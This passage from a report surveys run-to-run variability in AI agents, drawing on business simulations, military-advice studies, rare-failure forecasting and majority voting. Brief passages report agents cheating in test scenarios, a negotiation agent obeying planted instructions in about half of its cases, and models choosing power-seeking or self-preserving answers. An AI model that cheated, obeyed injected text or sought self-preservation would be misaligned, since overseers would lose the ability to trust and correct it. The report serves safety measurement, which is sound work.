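In Yagubyan's office tasks, by contrast, differences in arguments had no clear relation to correctness. One reason is that many of the arguments were search terms, and several searches can find the same colleague's address, whereas a dose enters the record exactly as the agent wrote it. Differences are more likely to matter in arguments that determine what the agent writes, sends or pays than in those that determine what it reads.

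Whether a small difference changes the outcome also depends on the receiving system. A calendar that treats "3 pm" and "15:00" as the same time will create the same event for both, but requests to the record server failed if the address was slightly different. An error message can give the agent a chance to try again, but MedAgentBench removed that chance. The two studies also used different models, so their results can't show how much each of these factors contributes.

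Tight limits can turn an otherwise harmless difference between runs into a failure. *ContractBench* (2026) ran agents three times on each of 33 tasks at temperature zero, with a simulated clock and seeded randomness in the environment. Eight tasks accounted for most of the variation between runs, and the other 25 were essentially deterministic. Runs varied because agents chose different strategies when data was about to expire or requests were limited. An extra lookup makes little difference in most tasks, but here it could use up the last request.

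### The same business, run again

Small differences can compound over long tasks, and simulated businesses measure the result in money. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an early example, agents ran a vending machine business. Even the most capable model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed badly. Failures typically began when the agent misread its situation, for instance by believing a delivery had already arrived. Language models also wrote the suppliers' replies, so some of the variation came from the environment.

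*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that variation. Its agents ran online stores for a simulated year, starting with ¥100,000. Fixed rules determined what customers bought and what prices suppliers accepted, and only the wording of the suppliers' messages changed between runs. Each of 18 models attempted the same year five times.

GPT-5.5 finished with an average of ¥702,000 across five runs but went bankrupt in two of them, so the three surviving runs must have averaged more than ¥1 million. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also each went bankrupt in two of five runs. Qwen3.7-Max survived every year, but its final assets ranged from ¥6,290 to ¥358,790.

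The rules of the simulation made early mistakes hard to undo. Sales revenue was held in escrow for nine days, none was available to withdraw in any run before day 15, and a run ended after ten consecutive mornings with an overdrawn account. Both of GPT-5.5's bankruptcies came on day 17, before any revenue had arrived. Buying too much stock in the first week of January could therefore bankrupt an agent within the month, while doing so in June would reduce its profit.

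Some choices that seem arbitrary lasted all year. In 72 of the 88 runs that made any sales, the agent sent at least 98 percent of its parcels at a single shipping speed. Yet for nine models, the share sent by fast shipping differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs of the same model. Fast shipping doubled the freight bill but reduced returns. Agents also repeated bad purchases, though they received no information about which supplier had sent a defective batch. Of 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved a supplier and product that the agent dealt with at least twice in the same run.

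Fan and colleagues attribute differences in outcome to the agent's policy "rather than to chance". That is reasonable for differences between models averaged over many runs. But the models used their vendors' default sampling settings, so two runs of the same model differ mostly by chance.

In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models ten times each in one simulated market, where an agent buys from suppliers and sells abroad. Differences between runs of the same model made up 35 percent of the variation in final net worth. That share depends on which models are included, and it would be higher for a more closely matched group. The table shows six of the models. Each started every run with $80,000.

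| Model | Mean final net worth | Standard deviation | Runs that kept the $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,000 | $67,000 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $169,000 | $47,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Fable 5 | $164,000 | $34,000 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,000 | $19,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | $112,000 | $43,000 | 8 of 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | $94,000 | $37,000 | 4 of 10 |

Opus 4.8 made a profit on average but lost money in six of ten runs. An owner with one shop and no reserves might reasonably prefer Fable 5 to Gemini, despite Fable 5's lower average. GPT-5.5 never lost money here but went bankrupt in two of five runs of *E-Commerce Bench*, so an agent that is steady in one business may be erratic in another.

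It can take time to see which run is doing better. Pan and colleagues copied a running business, let the copies continue separately and kept the two most successful. The final business was worth $109,000 when they selected every five days but only $93,000 when they selected every day, which was no better than the best of six independent runs. Stock takes days to arrive and sell, so the copy that leads after one day is often not the best one to keep. The test covered only one model in one market, but it suggests that an operator who compares runs early may stop the wrong one.

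### Advice in a military crisis

An agent's recommendations can also vary in ways that matter if a person acts on them. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models to advise the American president during a fictional confrontation between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers compared every pair of answers.

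Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary answers in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 as a sign that two answers differed in substance, and all five models showed this kind of inconsistency.

In one pair of answers with a score of 0.73, GPT-4 advised in one answer withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. In the other, it proposed $200 million for automated defense systems and letting naval crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia vessels. Both answers also recommended diplomacy through the United Nations.

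Lower temperatures reduced the inconsistency, but even at 0.2 the four OpenAI models' responses varied more than differences in wording alone would explain. At temperature zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning caused about as much variation as sampling at 0.2, except in GPT-4, where it caused less. An adviser using greedy decoding could therefore still change its recommendation because an officer phrased the question differently.

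These models are now old, and the score measures only how far apart two texts are, not whether one plan is more likely to start a war. The answers were more consistent when the prompt described a specific incident, such as a ship misfiring. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of sensible responses.

### Misbehaviour as a rate

An agent can break a rule in one run and follow it in the next, so one test isn't enough. The share of runs in which it breaks the rule is more informative. For example, a developer could run an agent many times in each of 25 scenarios and count how often it cheats.

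Like an average success rate, the overall cheating rate mixes differences between scenarios with chance within each one. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4 percent cheating rate as an agent that cheats 4 percent of the time in every scenario. An operator could make the first agent safe by keeping it away from one kind of task, and a single run of that scenario would reveal the problem. The second agent would probably pass a single run of any scenario, but it would have a 98 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

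Rates of misbehaviour can also be less certain than the main score on the same test. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents that bargain for their users. With three different seeds, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 30, 30 and 29 percent of cases. When its input contained planted instructions, it obeyed them in 57, 46 and 47 percent of cases. Fewer cases contained such instructions, so chance affected this rate more, and a ten-point drop after a safety fix could be luck.

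The rate also depends on whether the test resembles real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, and cuts each one off at a certain point. The new model then writes the next response, and OpenAI counts how often that response is bad. Models suspected a test about as often in these simulations as in real use, and the estimates beat those from other methods for types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. But the method loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out.

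### What clean tests can rule out

The formula for the chance that two runs diverge also applies to rare harm. If an agent takes a harmful action in a fraction $p$ of its runs, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ independent runs is $1-(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000, that chance is 3 percent in 300 runs and 63 percent in 10,000. At the same rate, a million runs a day would produce about 100 harmful actions on average.

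Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. An agent with a failure rate of 1 percent still has a 5 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row, so 300 passes without a failure show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 passes without a failure. At the same confidence level, the ten profitable runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in *Business Arena* are compatible with a loss in as many as one run in four.

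A failure rate has to be stated for the right unit, such as a single decision or a whole run. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the wrong file at each decision, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of doing so at least once in a run of 50 decisions.

Repeating one case thousands of times can give false confidence about other cases. Suppose the refund agent pays the wrong person in 1 percent of runs for 1 percent of customers, and never makes this error for the rest. Its average error rate is 1 in 10,000. In 10,000 runs, each with an independently and randomly chosen customer, the chance of at least one wrong payment is 63 percent. But if a developer picks one customer at random and runs that case 10,000 times, the chance of seeing the error is only 1 percent, because the other 99 percent of customers never trigger it.

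Developers can run fewer tests by using importance sampling, which makes rare events common and then corrects the estimate for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model, samples from them, and weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If an output has a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten in the unsafe version, each appearance counts as 1/100,000 of an event. With 500 samples, the method can estimate harmful-output rates of about 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful output.

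In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained the altered model to produce the event, without needing an example of it. They tested the method on more than 300 events with known rates, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest events with rates below 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. On GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples still had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

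The altered model has to find all the common ways the event can happen. If it misses one, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples may not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues tested only two small models on short texts, where they could check the true rates. The method also requires the model's weights, so customers of a hosted agent can't use it.

For some actions, an operator can avoid having to estimate how often an agent will take them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks record which classes of action each agent may take, under what conditions, and which controls contain it. An agent that failed a safety minimum would not be approved, even if its average performance were high. On platforms where staff build their own agents, software would make forbidden actions unavailable, because a single counterexample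 would disprove the claim that no agent can take them. This works only for actions the agent never needs, so it can't prevent wrong refunds by an agent whose job is to pay the right ones.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test without failures can still show how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures in a much larger deployment. For each query in a test set, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. They do this by sampling many answers or, for a specific piece of text, by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. They then convert each probability into a score:

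$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores, $\log S(\psi)$ plotted against $\psi$ is often roughly a straight line, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the score rises by half a point each time queries become ten times rarer.

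| How rare the query is | Score | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

Even the riskiest test queries produce a failure only about 1 percent of the time, so the developer may well have seen none. But among 100,000 queries, the riskiest is forecast to fail about 20 percent of the time.

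Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also found the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. In that case, an attacker who sends enough queries can succeed through sampling randomness alone.

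The method also predicted how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different instructions, but only on multiple-choice questions. Applying it to an agent would take more computation, because estimating one probability would require many complete runs of the same task. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set.

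Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user messages that a filter had marked as toxic. They counted a response as unwanted behaviour if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

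They trace the errors partly to chance, which usually makes the forecast too high, and partly to the shape of the distribution. The forecast is too low if scores among the rarest queries rise faster than the line predicts, or if deployment contains a dangerous kind of query missing from the test set. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to fail. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, but a deployment with ten billion would contain about a hundred. No method that uses only ordinary prompts can forecast those failures if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts gives little information about them.

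Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this training cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of three.

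## Does voting over repeated samples help?

Voting helps when the right answer is the one a model gives most often. It raised the accuracy of some 2022 models by more than 20 percentage points. For current agents, the gain is usually a few points at most, and on some tasks voting makes results worse. It can be more useful to have an agent act only when its runs agree, and stop or ask a person when they don't.

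### How self-consistency works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which means sampling one model several times on the same question, ignoring the reasoning and taking the most common final answer. In one of the paper's examples, a 60-mile bike trip has a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The model's greedy answer was 40 miles, because it left out the last 15. Two sampled answers reached the correct 25 by different calculations. Wang and colleagues reasoned that many lines of thought lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones.

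With voting over 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, up from 56.5 percent with greedy decoding. It gained 3.5 points on a set of science questions where it already scored 85.2 percent. In most cases, 5 or 10 samples gave most of the benefit. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters, and exam questions meet this condition much more easily than an agent's actions do.

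### What a majority can correct

Suppose three independent samples are each right with probability $p$, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The majority is right if all three samples are right or if exactly two are:

$$P = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| One sample | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.267 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.733 |
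| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.999 |

Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong. If an agent has a 60 percent chance of answering correctly on half its tasks and a 40 percent chance on the other half, voting, like greedy decoding, makes its results steadier but doesn't improve its average.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote even if it is less likely than all the wrong ones combined. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and each of six wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A vote of three samples, with ties broken at random, is then right 47 percent of the time. If the model instead has only one wrong answer, which it gives 60 percent of the time, the vote is right only 35 percent of the time. Whether voting helps therefore depends on how widely the model's mistakes are scattered.

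### Why current models gain less

Reasoning models seem more likely to repeat the same mistakes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, which kept each model's weights the same. Each model answered every question eight times. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent.

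Reasoning also leaves fewer mistakes to correct. With reasoning, the share of problems that the models got right less than half the time fell from 37 to 14 percent. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for other models, but it removed about a quarter of the errors for both. Reasoning models gain fewer points there mainly because they start closer to 100 percent.

Weighting votes by the model's confidence doesn't seem to help. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. Wang and colleagues got a similar result in 2022 with PaLM on GSM8K, where weighting answers by their probability scored 74.1 percent and a plain majority vote scored 74.4 percent.

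Other tests of newer models also found little gain from voting. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), eight reasoning models each answered questions from the American law school admission test five times, and voting had no meaningful effect. On the most recent test, the six larger models already got 92 to 100 percent right with one answer per question. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that gains leveled off early and that accuracy sometimes fell with many samples.

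Voting is also poorly suited to hard questions that the model usually gets wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 samples on graduate-level science questions. According to Althoubi's summary, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57 percent of questions for one small model and 66 percent for another. Average accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because a drop from 10 percent to zero on one question lowers the average by less than a rise from 60 to 100 percent on another raises it. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens was a usable way to predict which questions voting would help.

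### Voting on runs or on steps

An operator can let several runs finish and vote on their outcomes, or vote on each action before the agent takes it. Voting on each action gives a higher success rate in the following calculation, which assumes that an agent makes the right choice 99 percent of the time at each of 20 steps and that any mistake ruins the run.

| Method | Successful tasks |
|---|---|
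| One run | 82% |
| Majority of three finished runs | 91% |
| Majority of three at every step | 99.4% |

Voting at every step and voting over whole runs both use 60 model calls. Voting at every step does better because it removes a mistake before later steps build on it. When whole runs vote, one mistake anywhere in a run makes that run's vote wrong.

These figures assume that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Suppose instead that 19 steps never fail and one succeeds 82 percent of the time. The agent still completes 82 percent of tasks without voting, but voting at every step raises that only to 91 percent. If the agent gets the hard step right 40 percent of the time, voting lowers that to 35 percent. The ALFWorld household game was closer to this uneven case, with disagreement in only a minority of sampled states.

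### Acting only when runs agree

Mehta used the repeated HotpotQA runs to compare voting with a stricter rule that gives an answer only when three runs agree. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under each rule and how often three runs agreed.

| Model | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 10 | All 3 agree | Share of questions answered when all 3 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
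| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Taking a majority vote over three samples gained at most 2 points. Requiring the samples to agree gained 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, with the agent answering 54 to 62 percent of the questions.

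The two gains aren't directly comparable, because an agent that requires agreement skips many questions. Out of 100 questions, Claude with this rule gets about 54 right and 8 wrong, and leaves 38 unanswered. A single run gets about 82 right and 18 wrong. The rule prevents about 11 errors, but a single run would have answered about 27 of the 38 skipped questions correctly. The rule is worth using if a wrong answer would do serious harm and a person can handle the skipped questions.

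Neither rule can correct an error that the agent makes every time. Mehta calls a task consistent-wrong if the ten runs used at most two sequences of actions and the majority answer was wrong. These tasks made up 5.5 to 10 percent of the total, and Mehta treats them as the limit on what filtering can achieve. They accounted for 61 percent of Claude's errors but only 25 percent of Llama's, which helps explain why Llama gained most from voting. Mehta attributes these errors to an early wrong action, such as searching for the wrong person, that commits the agent to a wrong path. But the agent has to make the same early mistake in most runs for voting to fail.

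Gemini's results suggest that counting action sequences understates the problem. Three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17 percent of questions, but only 9 percent of its tasks were consistent-wrong, so many of its runs must have reached the same wrong answer through different action sequences. Operators who want to know how reliable agreement is should therefore measure how often agreed answers are wrong, rather than infer it from how similar the runs look.

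Even so, agreement was a better warning sign than the model's stated confidence. Mehta compared the two for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, using pairs of questions in which the model had failed one and succeeded on the other. Agreement was lower on the failed question in 65 to 74 percent of pairs. Stated confidence was lower on it in 48 to 55 percent of pairs, about the 50 percent expected from guessing.

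A model can often be wrong on difficult questions even when most of its samples agree. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the graduate-level science questions where more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from runs that students submitted separately, with no record of the exact model version.

### Good attempts are hard to recognize

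Voting is one way to choose among several attempts, and agents often produce a good attempt but can't identify it. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, gave ten models a large shared set of tools for searching, coding, reasoning and customer service, and each model had to work out which tools a request needed. Making four attempts instead of one increased the chance that at least one would succeed (pass@k) by about half on average.

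That improvement mostly disappeared when the agent had to commit to one attempt. Li and colleagues tried majority voting, asking the model to judge each attempt, and having it compare attempts in pairs. All three did worse than pass@k, and in some cases performance fell as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 as an outside judge generally worked less well than having a model judge its own attempts, perhaps because a model's own style of solution is easier for it to assess.

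The gap matters less where there is a reliable check outside the model. If a coding agent writes four patches and three are wrong in the same way, a vote would choose the wrong patch, but the agent can run a good set of tests and keep the one that passes.

### What happened when web agents voted at every step

Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested voting in agents that click, type and scroll through websites. At each step, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b proposed several actions, and the agent carried out the most common one. They ran the agents on two benchmarks. A program grades the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, and a language model grades the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, which are longer and use real websites.

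| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, voting over five proposed actions raised the success rate by 3.6 points but used almost five times as many tokens, and adding more proposals made no clear difference. On the longer tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell as the number of proposals rose. Lee and colleagues think votes for the same action were split because the model worded the action in different ways, even though they used another model call to group equivalent actions. They ran Online-Mind2Web only once per setting, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

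The same paper also tests an arbiter, an extra call that shows the model the proposed actions and asks it to choose one. With five proposals, success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 20.2 percent with voting to 27.4 percent with the arbiter, but it hardly changed on WebArena-Lite. The arbiter sometimes overruled a nearly unanimous vote. Runs where this happened succeeded 35.0 percent of the time, compared with 46.9 percent for other runs. Some of that gap could come from harder tasks, but in one case the paper examines, the arbiter rejected an action that nine of ten proposals supported, and the run failed.

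The proposed solution, CATTS, uses the arbiter only when the vote is close. Its success rate was 47.9 percent on WebArena-Lite and 32.0 percent on Online-Mind2Web, with fewer tokens than using the arbiter at every step. Those figures use the best cutoff for a close vote, which was chosen after the results were known. Averaged over all the cutoffs tested, the success rate on WebArena-Lite was 45.6 percent, still above plain voting.

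*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) evaluates arbiters that can overrule a majority vote by counting rescues, where overruling turns a wrong answer right, separately from regressions, where it turns a right answer wrong. An arbiter with 8 rescues and 5 regressions has the same net gain as one with 3 rescues and no regressions, but only the second is safe to add to an agent that already handles most cases well.

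### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage.

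MAKER makes a fresh model call for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position that results. The system keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and there is a single wrong alternative, the chance that the right one first gets $k$ votes ahead is

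$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. With a required lead of three votes, the system accepts a wrong move about once in a billion, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 percent. A simple majority of three would accept a wrong move about three times in a million, and would probably make at least one error in the puzzle. Requiring a lead also means the system takes extra votes only when the first three disagree. Most moves take only three votes, but one took 18 rounds.

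MAKER discards any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and samples again. Meyerson and colleagues found that roughly 10 percent of responses over about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. Long responses were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it helped because their errors tended to occur on the same moves. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. This happened much more often when the system kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, and less often when it discarded both.

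Several conditions made this work. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model never had to plan. Each prompt also contained everything needed to determine a single right move, and a program could compare answers exactly. The system made a move only after the vote, so a wrong vote did not by itself change the puzzle. At every step, the right move also had to be more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, and they used the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a known plan without error.

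The steps also had to be small. If each vote covers several moves, two samples are less likely to match, and the cost of running the model grows exponentially with the number of moves per vote. With one move per vote, the cost grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves. Few office tasks come divided into a million small steps with one right answer each, and voting achieved much less with the web agents, whose tasks lacked those conditions.

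### How to vote on actions

Before counting votes, the software has to decide which actions are the same. Suppose the refund agent makes five proposals. Two escalate the case, and three look up the order, one by email address, one by order number and one by customer name. If the software compares the text, each lookup gets one vote and escalation wins with two, even though most proposals were lookups. But if it compares only tool names, a $50 refund and a $500 refund count as the same action.

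Systems differ in how they decide whether two samples agree. MAKER requires an exact match. *D-Mem* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses a language model to check whether at least two of three answers mean the same thing, so that "Jan 2023" matches "January 2023". It then copies one of the majority answers word for word rather than blending them into a fourth. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) compares only the part of each output that contains the tool call, because two proposals can have different reasoning but the same action. For payments, ordinary code could put amounts and account numbers into a standard format and then require an exact match. Search terms could be grouped more loosely.

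The vote also has to happen before any action takes effect. If three refund agents each finish the job and then vote, the customer may receive three refunds. Step-level voting avoids this because the agent only proposes actions until one wins the vote. Voting on finished runs requires a separate copy of the environment for each run, which is easy for a folder of code but not for a bank or a live website. Separate copies also keep the votes independent. Mehta's agents could only search and read, but Mehta notes that if one run changed a shared database, that would affect the next run.

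Waiting for a vote slows the agent down. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent continue while a check runs in the background. If the check produces a substantially different output, the system returns to the last checked result and repeats the later steps. Continuing early saves time because checks often leave the output unchanged, but it is safe only for steps that the system can undo.

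Ro and colleagues also deliberately introduced faults to find which steps most needed checking. Faults in the last step did the most damage because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most. This is consistent with the argument for voting just before a consequential action, even when voting at every step would require too many samples.

### Act, abstain or ask

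The table shows how much the decision rule matters for the refund agent. It gives how often each rule leads to each result when the agent samples independently at temperature 1.

| Rule | Look up | Escalate | Refund | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0% |
| At least two of three agree | 74% | 15% | 2% | 9% |
| All three agree | 29% | 1% | 0.07% | 69% |

(Rounding makes the last row add up to slightly less than 100.)

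Requiring all three samples to agree almost eliminates impulsive refunds, but it also leaves the agent without a decision in most cases. It makes sense to require agreement only for refunds. The agent can look up an order after a single sample, because a needless lookup does no harm and the result often makes the next decision easier.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* makes a similar distinction for software agents. At each step the agent samples 16 proposals. If at least two would write something, the system looks for agreement among those. Otherwise it favors actions unlike those the agent has already taken, so that the agent explores.

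When there is no majority, the system needs another rule for choosing an action. Choosing at random brings back the variation that voting is meant to remove. More samples may settle the choice if one action is slightly ahead, and an arbiter can help if several actions are plausible. If the action is consequential, disagreement is a good reason to ask a person. Doing nothing isn't always safe, though, since a customer who never gets a refund is also worse off.

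Acting without asking for a review is cheaper when the chance of an error times its cost is less than the cost of the review. In Mehta's data, Claude was wrong on 12 percent of the questions where three runs agreed. If the same rate applied to refunds and a review cost $5, the agent should act alone only when a mistake would cost less than about $41. At the 18.5 percent error rate without the agreement check, the limit would be $27. The rates for refunds could be very different, so an operator would have to measure them.

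Requiring samples to agree works best against rare, random errors. If an agent has an independent 1 percent chance of choosing the same wrong action in each of three samples, all three will choose it about one time in a million. But if the agent always pays the wrong person for 1 percent of customers, all three samples will agree on each wrong payment.

### What the extra samples cost

Three full runs cost about three times as much as one. Mehta puts the cost of three HotpotQA runs at 3 to 15 cents per question, which is small compared with the cost of a wrong refund but large for a service that answers millions of simple questions. Long agent tasks are more expensive because the model must process a large context at every step. Ro and colleagues tested methods for checking a single output, including self-consistency, and found that they could multiply its cost by as much as 53.

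Stopping early avoids some of the sampling without changing the result. *EMS* (2026) collects votes one at a time and stops once the remaining ones can't change the majority. In a vote of three, two matching answers are enough. If each sample is right 90 percent of the time and there is only one wrong alternative, a vote needs about 2.2 samples on average. A rule that requires all three to agree can stop as soon as two differ.

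### Voting needs samples that differ

Greedy decoding removes the benefit of voting. If the arithmetic is also repeatable, every sample is the same, so $p$ is either 0 or 1 for each question. The formula $3p^2-2p^3$ then equals $p$, and the operator pays for two extra samples that don't improve accuracy.

Wang and colleagues found that voting benefits from varied answers. They compared sampling with beam search, a method that keeps several of the most probable texts and produces less varied ones. On a set of algebra questions, a small model scored 23.6 percent with greedy decoding, 21.2 percent when voting over ten answers from beam search, and 25.3 percent when voting over ten sampled answers. A single sampled answer was right only 19.7 percent of the time, so voting more than made up for the accuracy lost by sampling.

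Greedy decoding also makes agreement between runs meaningless as a condition for acting. In Mehta's test at temperature zero, a rule requiring all five runs to take the same actions would have accepted every answer from Claude and Gemini, including the wrong ones.

The samples don't have to differ much for voting to help. MAKER took its first vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. In a test of 10,000 moves at 0.1, no move was wrong in both of two separate sets of answers. Low temperature was enough there because the model's errors were rare and mostly unsystematic.

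If a model makes the same mistake at any reasonable temperature, something other than sampling has to vary the votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote. Wang and colleagues had earlier shuffled the worked examples in the prompt 40 times and voted over the greedy answers. This raised the accuracy of LaMDA, another Google model, from 17.1 to 19.2 percent on GSM8K, while voting over ordinary samples raised it to 27.7 percent. The votes can also come from different models, which helps only if those models make different mistakes.

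## Do independently built versions fail independently?

Separately built versions of a program fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Researchers found this with student programmers in the 1980s and again with coding agents in 2026. Voting among versions still reduces failures on average, but by less than it would if the versions failed independently. Mixing models closes more of this gap than mixing prompts or programming languages.

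### From spare parts to spare programs

Engineers often protect a critical hardware component by installing three copies and a voter that passes on the majority's output. If one copy wears out, the other two outvote it. Software failures come from mistakes in design or code rather than wear, and an identical copy contains the same mistakes.

In the 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs from the same specification, a computer runs them all on each input, and a voter picks the majority's output. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process that isolates the teams from one another to make their work as independent as possible. If the versions fail independently, a majority of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, just as with independent samples from one model.

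Builders of safety systems adopted a two-program form of the idea. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Both systems needed a safe state to fall back on because a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong.

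Some advocates went further and argued that voting would make up for less reliable versions, even ones supplied by hobbyists through mail order. Coding agents now produce extra versions about as cheaply. An operator could have three agents write the code that checks refunds, or have models from three companies each propose how to handle a customer's case.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

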